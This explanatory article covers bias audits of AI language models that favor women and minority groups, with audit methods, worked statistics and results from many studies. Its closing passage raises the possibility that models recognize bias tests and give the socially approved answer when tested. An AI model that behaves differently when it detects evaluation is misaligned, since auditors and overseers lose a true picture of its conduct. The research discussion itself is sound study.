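# How to interpret bias audits in which AI models favor historically disadvantaged groups

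## What is a counter-stereotypical preference, and how does an audit detect one?

A bias audit of a language model tests whether the model's decisions about people change with traits such as race, sex or religion. Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and companies have begun to use them to screen job applicants and assess other kinds of application. Many recent audits have found that when two people are identical except for their group, the model more often approves the woman, the Black applicant or the member of a minority religion. The original worry was instead that models would repeat the prejudices in the human writing they learn from.

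In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 two versions each of 2,500 invented loan applications, with the same finances but a different sentence about the applicant's religion. They found one such preference: Claude approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often. In its written reasoning for one pair where the decision flipped, Claude treated the same debt-to-income ratio as prohibitive in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other, without citing religion in either.

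A counter-stereotypical preference is a measured tendency to favor the group one would expect to do worse, based on stereotypes or past discrimination. "Preference" here means a pattern in decisions. It does not imply that the model wants anything or that the pattern is wrong.

Writers use "bias" in two senses. Arcuschin and colleagues use it descriptively, for any systematic shift in decisions that some feature of the input causes. In the normative sense, a bias is an *unfair* shift. The same researchers found two models that approved more loans when the application had a formal tone. That is a bias in the descriptive sense, but whether it is unfair depends on what a lender may reasonably care about. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) make a normative claim in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, concluding from an audit of resume screening that a screener that favors one group, in either direction, fails a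 basic requirement of equal treatment. That may well be right, but counting decisions cannot establish it. Part of the judgment is already in the audit method, which assumes that otherwise identical people from different groups should get similar decisions, as Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) note in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*.

### Field experiments on employers

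The method is older than language models. Economists studying employment discrimination used to compare Black and White workers with similar records in survey data. But employers see things about applicants that surveys don't record, so a remaining difference in pay or employment proves little. Other researchers sent matched pairs of trained actors to real interviews, but the actors differed in many small ways and knew what the study was for. Written applications avoid these problems, and researchers in Britain were already using them around 1970.

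The best-known American version is that of Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*. In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented resumes, normally four to an ad. Chance decided which resumes carried a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh, and which a distinctively Black one, such as Jamal Jones. The names came from Massachusetts birth records, and the researchers then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. (Maurice and Jerome failed that check: both are statistically distinctive, but many people did not hear them as Black names.)

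Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black names 6.45%, a gap of 3.20 percentage points. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated that a White name was worth about as much as eight more years of experience. The experiment could also have detected a preference for Black applicants, which some people at the time believed affirmative action had created, but it found the opposite. Employers treated the White names better in about 8.4% of the ads and the Black names better in 3.5%. They treated the two alike in the remaining 88%, mostly because they called nobody.

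Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) repeated the exercise on a far larger scale in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, in pairs with one White-coded and one Black-coded name. Employers contacted 25.1% of the White-coded applicants and 23.0% of the Black-coded ones. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers found no sign that any company favored Black names. Michigan Public (2024) reported that, in a follow-up naming 97 of the companies, the worst offenders called presumably White applicants roughly 24% more often than presumably Black ones.

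Pooled results show that employers favor White applicants. Pager's *Meta-Analysis of Field Experiments Shows No Change in Racial Discrimination in Hiring* found that White applicants in American experiments since 1989 received on average 36% more callbacks than Black applicants, with no change over 25 years. A later analysis of 90 studies from several countries found that applicants of color had to send about 50% more applications per callback, according to Northwestern University's *Racial discrimination in hiring remains a persistent problem* (2023).

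There is at least one exception. *Do black lives matter to employers?* (Kirk and Rovira, 2022) reports an experiment that was under way in Boston and Philadelphia when the police murder of George Floyd set off mass protests in 2020. In the weeks that followed, the White advantage shrank and even turned into a Black advantage. This is weak evidence about the size of the change, because the later wave had only 424 applications, the Black and White applicants applied to different jobs, and a pandemic was disrupting the labor market. It is still a reason not to assume that results from human employers stay constant over time.

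### Three baselines

When an audit result is called a reversal, the baseline could be the cultural stereotype about a group, the record of how human decision-makers have treated that group, or equal treatment, meaning no gap. The choice of baseline hardly matters for race in American hiring, because a preference for Black-coded names departs from all three.

Gender is different because employers don't consistently follow the familiar stereotype that men are stronger candidates for engineering or management. Kline and colleagues found almost no average difference between male and female names, because apparel stores tended to favor women while wholesalers of durable goods tended to favor men. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) uses a human benchmark in which women do about 4% better than men. So a model that slightly favors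 women contradicts the stereotype and departs from equal treatment, but behaves much as employers do.

The choice of baseline also affects the result for disability, but in a different way. The models that Wang and colleagues tested selected disabled candidates 6% less often than other candidates, whereas human employers responded to disabled candidates 41% less often. By the standard of equal treatment, the models discriminate against disabled candidates, though much less than the employers did. A model with no racial gap would meet that standard but differ sharply from the human record.

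An audit directly measures how far a model departs from equal treatment. The other two comparisons need outside evidence that matches the case being audited. The experiments on employers, for instance, did not cover religion in lending, so they provide no human figure to compare with Claude's 3.7 points.

### From paired applications to a gap

Gao and colleagues applied the design of Kline, Rose and Walters to fourteen language models. For each of about 6,000 real job postings, they created four pairs of candidates. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. The researchers instructed each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the candidate a phone screen. They set the models' randomness to zero so that chance variation in the answers would not affect the comparison.

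This is a paired audit, a test that submits two cases identical except for a sign of group membership and compares the decisions. The sign is called the cue. Here it is a name, but other audits use an explicit statement or a dialect. The task, the prompt, the cue and the permitted form of answer together make up the probe, and any gap between the decisions is always a result for that particular probe. Models are easier to audit than employers in one respect, because a model can judge each version of the same file separately, with no memory of the other. When auditing employers, Kline and colleagues left a day or two between pairs of applications to avoid detection, and varied other details at random.

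The arithmetic is short. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs to a model, with these invented results:

| | White-coded name: yes | White-coded name: no |
|---|---|---|
| Black-coded name: yes | 300 | 28 |
| Black-coded name: no | 12 | 660 |

The Black-coded names got 300 + 28 = 328 yeses, a rate of 32.8%. The White-coded names got 300 + 12 = 312, or 31.2%. The gap is 1.6 percentage points in favor of Black-coded names.

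The 300 pairs with two yeses add equally to both rates, so they cancel in the subtraction, and the 660 pairs with two noes add to neither. The gap is therefore (28 − 12) / 1,000. Its direction depends only on the 40 discordant pairs, those in which the two versions got different answers. Such pairs can be rare. In the fourteen models Gao and colleagues studied, between 547 and 3,643 of 24,024 pairs were discordant, depending on the model.

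McNemar's test asks whether the discordant pairs lean one way more than chance would explain. If the name made no difference, each of them would be as likely to favor one name as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. With b pairs favoring one group and c favoring the other, the test statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

where the 1 is a small correction for approximating whole-number counts with a smooth curve. Here that gives (16 − 1)² / 40 = 225 / 40, or about 5.6. Under the coin-toss assumption a value at least that large turns up about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02), which passes the usual 5% threshold.

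Suppose a second model answered yes to both versions in 120 pairs, only to the Black-coded name in 208 and only to the White-coded name in 192. Its rates are again 32.8% and 31.2%, a gap of 1.6 points. But the test statistic is 225 / 400, about 0.56, and p is about 0.45. Changing the name often changes this model's answer, in both directions, so a surplus of 16 could easily arise by chance. The same gap can therefore be decent evidence of a preference in one model and close to none in another.

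Many papers report a ratio instead of a gap. In the example, the ratio is 32.8 / 31.2, or about 1.05, which means the model responded positively to Black-coded names 5% more often. Doubling gives a ratio of 2 and halving gives 0.5, which are different distances from 1. Taking the natural logarithm makes the scale symmetric. Equal treatment becomes 0, the example becomes about +0.05, and swapping the groups changes only the sign. Wang and colleagues call this figure the log discrimination ratio. Human employers score −0.379 for race on this scale, which means 32% fewer positive responses for Black applicants.

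Gaps and ratios can give quite different impressions of the same behavior, because a ratio also depends on how often the decision-maker says yes. The 3.20-point gap in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment amounted to 50% more callbacks, since callbacks were scarce, while the 2.1-point gap at Kline and colleagues' companies amounted to 9%. GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model and the oldest that Gao and colleagues tested, favored White-coded names by 2.12 points, but it accepted 91% of all candidates, so the relative advantage was only a little over 2%. The gap looks large again when measured by rejections, because the model rejected Black-coded names about a quarter more often. Gao and colleagues describe the model's gap as bigger than the human one, which they put at 1.6 points, but it nearly matches the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues report as their main result.

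A gap of zero does not prove that a system treats groups equally. Gaebler and colleagues imagine a system that deletes names and pronouns from resumes before evaluating them. It would pass a name-based audit but could still treat groups differently because of other resume details that correlate with race or sex.

### How a language model is made

Most explanations trace counter-stereotypical preferences to a particular stage of a model's training. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing. The resulting pre-trained model can continue a document plausibly, but it is an unreliable assistant and may reproduce whatever attitudes the documents contain.

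Everything after that is post-training. Developers show the model example answers to imitate, including safety data, which are examples of how to handle harmful or prejudiced requests. They also collect preference labels from annotators, people who write or rank answers for this purpose. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developers use many such labels to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer, and then adjust the main model so that its answers score higher. The judgments of a limited number of annotators can therefore affect answers to prompts that none of them saw.

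Gaebler and colleagues describe this last phase as key to avoiding the overtly discriminatory output of untuned models, but also as a possible source of new biases that are hard to predict. One explanation for the audit results is overcorrection, in which training meant to remove bias against a group makes the model favor that group. Another attributes the results to who the annotators are. Some developers release versions of a model from before and after post-training, so researchers can run the same audit on both. Wang and colleagues did this with ten such pairs.

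## How often do audits find these preferences, and how large are they?

Most audits of models released since 2024 have found either no clear gap or a gap in favor of women and racial minorities, usually of a few percentage points or less. Audits of earlier models had more mixed results, and some recent audits still find gaps against these groups.

### Early audits, 2023 to 2025

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first large audits to find a model favoring historically disadvantaged groups. In it, Anthropic researchers tested their company's own model, Claude 2.0. They had a language model draft questions that a decision-maker might put to an AI system, about mortgages, parole, scholarships and other matters. They read 96 drafts and kept 70. In each of these, a yes would clearly benefit the person described.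 They then filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which produced 9,450 questions.

The researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to "yes" and converted it to log-odds, with a 60-year-old White man as the baseline at zero. A group at +1 on this scale would have a 73% chance of a yes where the baseline man had a 50% chance. Claude 2.0 favored women, non-binary people and non-White people over the baseline, and it disfavored people over 60. The advantage of Black over White subjects appeared on nearly all of the 70 questions. It was much smaller, and no longer statistically significant, when only a name signaled race.

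For *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler and colleagues took the resumes and interview transcripts of 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each file by changing the name, the pronouns and other signs of race and gender, and had eleven models rate every version from 1 to 5. The models slightly favored women and non-White candidates, though the racial differences were smaller in the two Mistral models. The differences in hiring rates were a few percentage points, according to the study's *Supplemental Material*, and were widest when only the highest ratings counted as a yes.

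The pattern in GPT-3.5 persisted when Gaebler and colleagues reworded the prompt, moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia, or told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance. The race result is more surprising than the gender result, because two thirds of the real applicants were women, so a model that favors women for school teaching isn't obviously going against a stereotype.

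Other audits from the same period found the opposite preference, or none. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) lists three from 2024 that found penalties against minority applicants, though those audits also showed the model one applicant at a time. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two resume-screening audits of the same version of GPT-3.5, one of which found extensive gender and racial bias while the other found neither. Researchers also disagree about what some of these audits found. Gaebler and colleagues cite a 2023 audit by Veldanda and colleagues as finding bias in the opposite direction from their own, while Gao and colleagues describe it as finding no detectable bias on race or gender.

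### Fourteen models under one test

The early audits used different tasks, cues and models, so comparing them can't show whether the models themselves changed. Gao and colleagues ran the same test on fourteen models. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of resumes to test for racial preferences, and thirteen also judged 48,048 pairs to test for gender preferences. The table gives each gap in percentage points, with the favored group. "Unclear" marks a gap whose 95% confidence interval includes zero, and an asterisk marks a result that fails the correction explained below.

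| Model | Release date given | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | White 2.12 | Men 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | Black 0.35 (unclear) | Women 5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | Black 0.61 | Women 1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | Black 3.01 | Women 0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2024 | Black 0.70 | Women 0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Nov 2024 | Black 0.16 (unclear) | Women 0.53 |
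| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | Black 0.37* | Women 0.03 (unclear) |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | Black 0.16 (unclear) | Women 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | Black 1.04 | Women 2.12 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | Nov 2025 | Black 0.40* | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | Black 1.04 | Women 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | Black 0.14 (unclear) | Men 0.11 (unclear) |
| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | Black 0.67 | Women 0.18* |
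| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | Black 1.60 | Women 0.67 |

(The date for Claude Haiku 4.5 is probably a year too early.)

At the usual 5% threshold, fourteen independent tests have about an even chance of producing at least one false alarm, even if no model has any preference. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it to about 0.36%. Two race results, those for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, don't meet the lower threshold. That leaves seven models with a statistically significant preference for Black-coded names and one for White-coded names. On gender, nine models favor women after correction and one favors men.

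Gao and colleagues think the direction of the bias reversed between model generations because the 2023 model reproduced the prejudice in its training text and later post-training overcorrected for it. They think the newest methods are bringing models back toward neutrality.

The first step of that account depends on only GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model in the panel from 2023. Other evidence on models from that period conflicts with this step. Claude 2.0 already favored women and non-White people in Tamkin and colleagues' audit, and GPT-3.5 itself favored women and minorities in the audit of teaching applications. The teaching audit used the 0125 snapshot of GPT-3.5 and asked for a rating of a long file, whereas Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no on a short profile, so the model version or the task could explain the conflicting results. But the direction of GPT-3.5's preferences is too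 unstable for it to represent a whole generation of models.

The return to neutrality is also doubtful as a general trend. OpenAI's smaller models fit this pattern, with a race gap that went from 2.12 points in favor of White-coded names to 0.61 points in favor of Black-coded names, and then to no clear gap. But GLM-5.1, made by the Chinese company Zhipu and the newest model in the panel, has the second-largest gap in favor of Black-coded names.

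GPT-5.4-mini has no clear gap on race or gender, but its answer still changed with the name in 1,775 pairs, about 7% of the total, compared with 1,396 for GPT-3.5-turbo. The changes nearly canceled out, with 904 in favor of the Black-coded name and 871 in favor of the White-coded one. Some of them may be noise, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt even with its randomness set to zero.

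Gao and colleagues also report that models which favor Black-coded names tend to favor women, and they take this as a sign that one training mechanism produces both preferences. Their table gives little support for this pattern. The correlation across the thirteen models with results for both race and gender is about 0.3, and it falls to roughly zero without GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku has by far the largest preference for women but no clear preference on race, while Llama-3.1-8B has the largest preference for Black-coded names and only a modest one for women.

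### Preferences that the model's reasoning leaves out

Gao and colleagues allowed the models only one word per answer. Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loan approval and university admissions. They let the models reason in writing before deciding, and looked for influences on the decision that the reasoning didn't mention.

The researchers also don't choose in advance which features to test. For each task, a separate language model reads 30 sample applications, without seeing any decisions, and proposes features that might matter. Another model call then writes two versions of each application, one that emphasizes the feature and one that removes or reverses it, and a judging model rejects features whose two versions differ in other ways. The audited model decides on both versions, and the researchers apply McNemar's test to the pairs where the decisions differ, with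 a Bonferroni correction for the number of features. Finally, they discard any feature that the audited model cites as a reason in more than 30% of the responses where its decision changed.

In six of the seven models, all 22 remaining gender biases favored women, and all 21 remaining race or ethnicity biases favored the minority group. These counts exclude xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, which discussed applicants' demographics so openly that few of its biases qualified as unmentioned. Those few favored the same groups. The gaps ranged from about 1.5 to 6 percentage points.

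These 43 findings overlap because the hypothesis step often proposes the same idea in several forms, and the researchers count each form that survives. In the hiring task, for example, one gender feature swaps pronouns, another changes a first name from Neil to Neila, and a third adds a phrase such as "male Director." Claude Sonnet 4 alone has four gender biases in hiring. The 21 race and ethnicity results also include the preference for minority religions in Claude's loan decisions. Merging the duplicates still leaves a preference for women in 12 of the 18 possible combinations of model and task, and a preference for minorities in 10 of the 18, across models from several developers.

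The remaining combinations aren't evidence of equal treatment. In many of them, the model responded to the feature but mentioned it, so the filter removed it. In admissions, where models often mention applicants' backgrounds, the filter removed roughly 80% of the candidate features before the audit tested their effects.

Estimates that pass a strict threshold tend to be too large, because smaller ones are filtered out. Arcuschin and colleagues say their effect sizes should be read as lower bounds because their threshold hides borderline cases, but this only supports treating the number of biases as a lower bound. The measured size of a bias also depends on how the versions are worded. The researchers had the versions for one gender feature written three times and tested all three sets on the same model, Google's Gemma 3 12B. The gap in favor of women was 2.0 points with two of the sets and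 0.2 with the third. The direction of the gap was the same with all three sets, as it was for each of the other eight features they checked this way.

### Audits that point the other way

Averages for race can hide a difference between men and women of the same race. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) put distinctive names on randomized resumes and had OpenAI's GPT score each one from 0 to 100. In the version published in 2025, which used about 361,000 resumes, women got higher scores and Black men lower ones, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026). Black women were favored, according to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026). The preference for disadvantaged groups therefore did not extend to Black men. The race gaps in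 Gao and colleagues' table average over men and women, so they can't show a split like this. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) also reports a penalty only for Black men, from one Gemini model rating resumes for a human-resources job, but that result was exploratory and was not corrected for multiple tests.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi's own audit, from September 2026, varied the job advertisement. They asked six small open models to rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate described only by race. Each of the twenty jobs had two advertisements. One stressed equal opportunity and welcomed people from underrepresented backgrounds. The other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" and "polished professional style", which research on elite employers has linked to excluding outsiders.

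| Candidate's stated race | Equal-opportunity wording | "Cultural fit" wording |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 |

The second wording lowered the scores of non-White candidates the most, which the researchers describe as a penalty. But White candidates had the lowest average score under both wordings. The other groups' lead shrank, and nearly vanished for Black candidates. Only Mistral's model reversed direction, scoring non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones under the "cultural fit" wording.

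This is weaker evidence about hiring than it looks. The models saw no information about qualifications, and they were asked whether to recommend the job to a person rather than whether to recommend that person to the employer. A recruiter who reads that an employer welcomes underrepresented applicants might reasonably point such applicants toward the job. The gender results showed a similar pattern. Women scored 0.42 points higher than men when the advertisement used words such as "supportive" and 0.13 points lower when it used words such as "competitive".

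Keita and colleagues found that models consistently favored men when estimating pay. They gave five models 2,484 resumes, each in twelve versions, and had the models play either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. The average salary estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role.

Part of this difference comes from the wording of the resumes, because the female versions carried descriptions such as "empathetic" and the male versions "decisive". To separate the effect of gender from that of the descriptions, the researchers combined male and female names with both kinds of description on 300 of the resumes and tested four of the models. With the descriptions held equal, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models when they played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they played a senior expert. Where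 the researchers detected this effect, it made up between a third and three fifths of the full difference.

GPT-4o-mini is in both this study and Gao and colleagues' panel. When prompted to act as the ordinary recruiter, it set the man's salary an average of $899 higher than the woman's in the versions with White names. When choosing candidates for phone screens, it favored women by 1.85 percentage points.

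### The newest models

Two audits from September 2026 cover later models, with different results. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten open models released in 2025 or later, each from a different developer. Each model had to choose which of two applicants with different careers to call back for a vacancy. The researchers then changed one applicant's name and graduation date and asked again. They ran each version twenty times, listing each applicant first in half of the trials. The models tended to prefer Black, female and younger applicants. The preference for women reached 9.8 percentage points in Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3.

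The age result shows that models don't favor every group that faces discrimination. All ten models called back older applicants less often, by 1.2 to 12.7 points. The largest of these gaps exceeds any race or gender gap in Gao and colleagues' panel. Claude 2.0 had the same tendency in 2023.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested larger and newer systems, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They put names that signal race and gender on otherwise identical applications for jobs, loans and emergency care, and asked for ratings, rankings and yes-or-no decisions. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction. When the systems decided whether to shortlist a job applicant, the gap was 0.2 points in favor of White names, with a confidence interval from 0.5 points in their favor to 0.2 points in favor of Black names.

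In the hiring ratings, Black names averaged 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, in line with the older pattern, but this difference was also not statistically significant after the correction. The study used only twelve base applications in each field and pooled its five models. One of them was Qwen3.5-397B, for which Gao and colleagues found a gap of 1.04 points in favor of Black-coded names, and pooling could hide a gap that large in a single model. Even so, the interval is narrow enough that a typical gap of one point or more is unlikely for these models on this test. The preference may be fading in the leading commercial systems while persisting in smaller open ones, but the two audits differ too much in design to establish this.

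### What one to three points amounts to

Suppose a model screens 100,000 Black applicants and 100,000 equally qualified White applicants. If the approval rate is one percentage point higher for Black applicants, the model approves 1,000 more Black applicants than White applicants. With a three-point gap, the difference is 3,000. Even the one-point gap affects many people at that scale, and an employer could easily detect it in its records if the applicants really were equally qualified.

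For one applicant, the same gap is small, raising a 45% chance of a callback to between 46% and 48%. Someone in the favored group would have to send 33 to 100 applications to expect one extra callback. In Bone and colleagues' ten models, measures of how well a person's record fitted the vacancy accounted for 16.5% of the variation in callback rates, compared with 1.6% for race, gender and age together. Inconsistency may also harm an individual more than the average preference does. In 15% of pairs, changing the name changed Llama-3.1-8B's answer, but most of those changes canceled out, leaving a gap of three points.

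The relative advantage can be larger than the gap in percentage points. Claude 3 Haiku selected only about a quarter of candidates, so its 5.80-percentage-point gap meant that women advanced roughly 26% more often than men.

Small gaps can also add up if many employers rely on similar models. Human discrimination varies widely between companies, so an applicant whom one employer rejects may do better with another. Bone and colleagues counted the applicants who had less than a 50% chance of selection with at least nine of their ten models. Overall, 17.3% were in that position, but the share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% depending on the combination of race, gender and age. Age accounted for most of this variation, with average rates of 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones.

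## Why can one model favor a group in one test and disfavor it in another?

GPT-4o-mini favored women for phone screens but men on pay, and such reversals are not unusual. The direction of a gap can depend on the model's task, how many candidates it sees at once, how obvious the comparison is, and how much realistic detail the prompt contains. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, varied the first three in one experiment on requests for financial help.

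Lukk wrote 75 short appeals by hand, asking for money for medical bills, rent or education, and used about 1.3 million real GoFundMe crowdfunding campaigns to guide their length and content. Each appeal had eight versions, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, for a total of 600 requests. Only the name signaled race and gender. Signaling them through dialect or an explicit statement can give a different result. Lukk chose names that people rate as similarly competent and hardworking, to make those impressions less likely to explain a gap.

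Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did three tasks. They rated the priority of single requests from 1 to 5, ranked sets of two to five requests, and divided $10,000 among the requests in each set.

### Rating and ranking

The models gave slightly higher ratings to Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants than to White ones. But when they compared requests side by side, they ranked Asian claimants below White ones. "Unclear" in the table again means the 95% confidence interval includes zero.

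| Compared with White claimants | Rating, 1 to 5 | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.09 points higher | no clear difference |
| Hispanic | 0.06 points higher | 0.044 places lower (unclear) |
| Asian | 0.05 points higher | 0.067 places lower |

These differences are tiny. A penalty of 0.067 places amounts to losing one place in about one of every fifteen rankings. Only the result for Asian claimants clearly changes direction, and even there the confidence interval for the rating advantage starts at 0.005 points, just above zero. So the experiment is evidence that the same models can reverse direction on the same requests, but not that reversals are large or common.

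The models always rated requests one at a time and always ranked them in sets, so we can't tell whether the change came from the switch from rating to ranking or from seeing several claimants together.

Lukk argues that design choices like these explain why earlier audits disagree, but they probably explain only some of the disagreement. Lukk lists four earlier audits as finding discrimination against women or minorities. Three of them asked for ratings of single applicants, the same format in which the models Lukk tested favored minorities. Something else, such as differences in the models, names or application materials, must have contributed to the conflicting results.

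### One candidate or two

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) compared separate and side-by-side judgments of the same CVs. The test covered 22 models and 70 professions, with ten job descriptions per profession. Every prompt contained a job description and two CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and the model had to pick the better candidate. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again.

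The models picked the woman 56.9% of the time. All 22 favored women, and together they picked women more often than men in all 70 professions, although the difference for carpenters was not statistically significant. Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised the women's share to 58.9%. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated which label stood for the woman, the preference disappeared.

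The preference nearly vanished when the models scored each CV on its own, on a scale of 1 to 10. Women still scored higher overall, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the difference was not significant for any individual model.

These results are compatible. Picking between two CVs is a forced choice, meaning the model must pick one and can't call them equal. If a model would give both CVs an 8, the scores show no gap, but a very slight lean toward women could decide many such cases in a forced choice. The same can happen when a model must choose whose life to save. For an employer, the better guide is the test that more closely resembles how it uses the model. A company that scores thousands of applications separately should expect something closer to the small difference in ratings, while one that asks a model to decide between two well-matched finalists should worry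 more about the 56.9% from the forced choices.

The order of the candidates mattered more than their gender. The models picked the first candidate 63.5% of the time. All but one leaned significantly this way, and the exception, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, leaned toward the second.

Each pair appeared twice, once with the woman listed first and once with the man first, so we can calculate from the two averages how often women won from each position. Let *f* be the percentage of the time women won when listed first and *s* the percentage when listed second. Women won 56.9% overall, so *f* + *s* = 113.8. First-listed candidates won 63.5% of the time, which is the average of *f* and 100 − *s* (the percentage for men listed first), so *f* − *s* = 27. Women therefore won about 70% of the time when listed first and 43% when listed second.

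An auditor who always listed the man first would have seen men win about 57% of the time, and might have reported that models that favor women are biased against them. Rozado and Lukk both avoided this error by balancing the order.

### Choosing a person and setting a salary

Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024), in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 chose women more often but recommended lower pay for them. In one hiring test, each model had to choose one of eight names, covering four racial groups and both genders, and was told that the candidates had similar education and experience. GPT-3.5 chose white women most often in 28 of 40 occupations, and Llama 3 did so in 26. In the main pay test, the models read one biography at a time under varying names and recommended a salary. They recommended less for women than for men in nearly all occupations with a statistically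 significant gap. The average size of those gaps was 0.73% for GPT-3.5 and 1.17% for Llama 3.

Black men showed the opposite pattern. GPT-3.5 chose them more often than any other group in only one occupation, and Llama 3 did so in two, but each model offered them higher salaries than it offered White men in 16 of 28 occupations.

Besides the decision, the tests differ in that the pay test included a biography and showed one candidate at a time. Nghiem and colleagues also ran the pay test without a biography, which made it closer to the hiring test. In that version, GPT-3.5 had significant gender gaps in only four occupations and favored women in three of them. Llama 3 still offered women less in 11 of the 12 occupations where it had a gap. The reversal is therefore more robust for Llama 3 than for GPT-3.5.

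Suggesting a salary is also a different task from choosing whom to hire. Women earn less than men in most occupations, so a model that estimates typical pay could reproduce that gap even if it favors women in hiring. This might also help explain the pay gaps that Keita and colleagues found in later models, though neither audit tested the idea.

The split also appears outside hiring and pay. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compares ten bias tests on the same ten leading models. The models favored women in forced-choice decisions, but still followed male stereotypes in free writing and when interpreting ambiguous pronouns. The tests all detected bias, but their rankings of the models agreed no better than chance, so a buyer looking for the least biased model could get a different answer from each test.

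### Obvious and disguised comparisons

How Lukk's models divided money depended heavily on how obvious the comparison was. In the obvious version, the requests in a set were identical except for the names. In the disguised version, each claimant also described a different problem. Lukk balanced the names and problems across prompts so that no racial group had more serious problems overall.

The median model split the money equally in 100% of the sets in the obvious version. Grok 4.20 was the main exception, splitting it equally in only about a third of the sets that compared races. In the disguised version, the median fell to 2% for race and 28% for gender.

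Something similar happened in the ranking task, where some models gave several claimants the same rank even though the rules did not allow ties. They did this in 6.8% of the obvious race comparisons and in 0.06% of the disguised ones.

The disguised requests describe different needs, so an unequal split is not in itself a sign of bias. Bias would suggest itself if one group got more on average once the problems balanced out. By that measure, the average race gap rose from $36 in the obvious version to $121 in the disguised one, or about 5% of an equal share of $2,500. The average gender gap rose from $25 to $102.

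These dollar figures are absolute gaps, so they do not show which group gained. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap and ignored its direction. If one model gave Black claimants $100 more than White claimants and another gave them $100 less, the average absolute gap would be $100, even though neither group gained overall.

Another drawback of absolute gaps is that random variation can only push them up from zero. A model that always splits equally has a gap of exactly zero, but one that responds to the different stories will give the groups somewhat different averages by chance, even if names have no effect on it. Some of the rise from $36 to $121 could be such noise. Lukk may be right to conclude that obvious comparisons understate the disparities models produce, but the size of the understatement is uncertain.

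The explanation of a person's need had a much larger effect than the name. Lukk wrote the 75 appeals by giving each of fifteen situations five different explanations. In different versions of one situation, the claimant had lost a job after weak sales, had quit to look for something better, or had been missing shifts because of drinking. On average, the models gave $469 more to people whose need had an outside cause than to people whose own choice had caused it. This second group got $691 more than people with a stigmatized cause such as drinking. Among people with a stigmatized cause, those who had started to address it, for example by getting treatment, received $795 more than those who had not. That last average falls to about $590 without Grok 4.20, which had a difference of $3,508.

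The exact amounts depend on the prompt's wording. On a subset of the disguised requests, the median difference between an outside cause and the person's own choice rose from $165 to $381 when the prompt asked who was "most deserving of support." But the direction of the difference was almost always the same across models and in all three tasks, unlike the direction of the effects of race.

### Do models recognize a bias test?

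Lukk gives three possible readings of the equal splits:

- The models detect that someone is testing them and give the socially approved answer.
- The models have learned to respond this way to text that resembles published bias tests, without inferring anything about the purpose of the prompt.
- Equal shares are simply the correct answer when requests differ only in a name.

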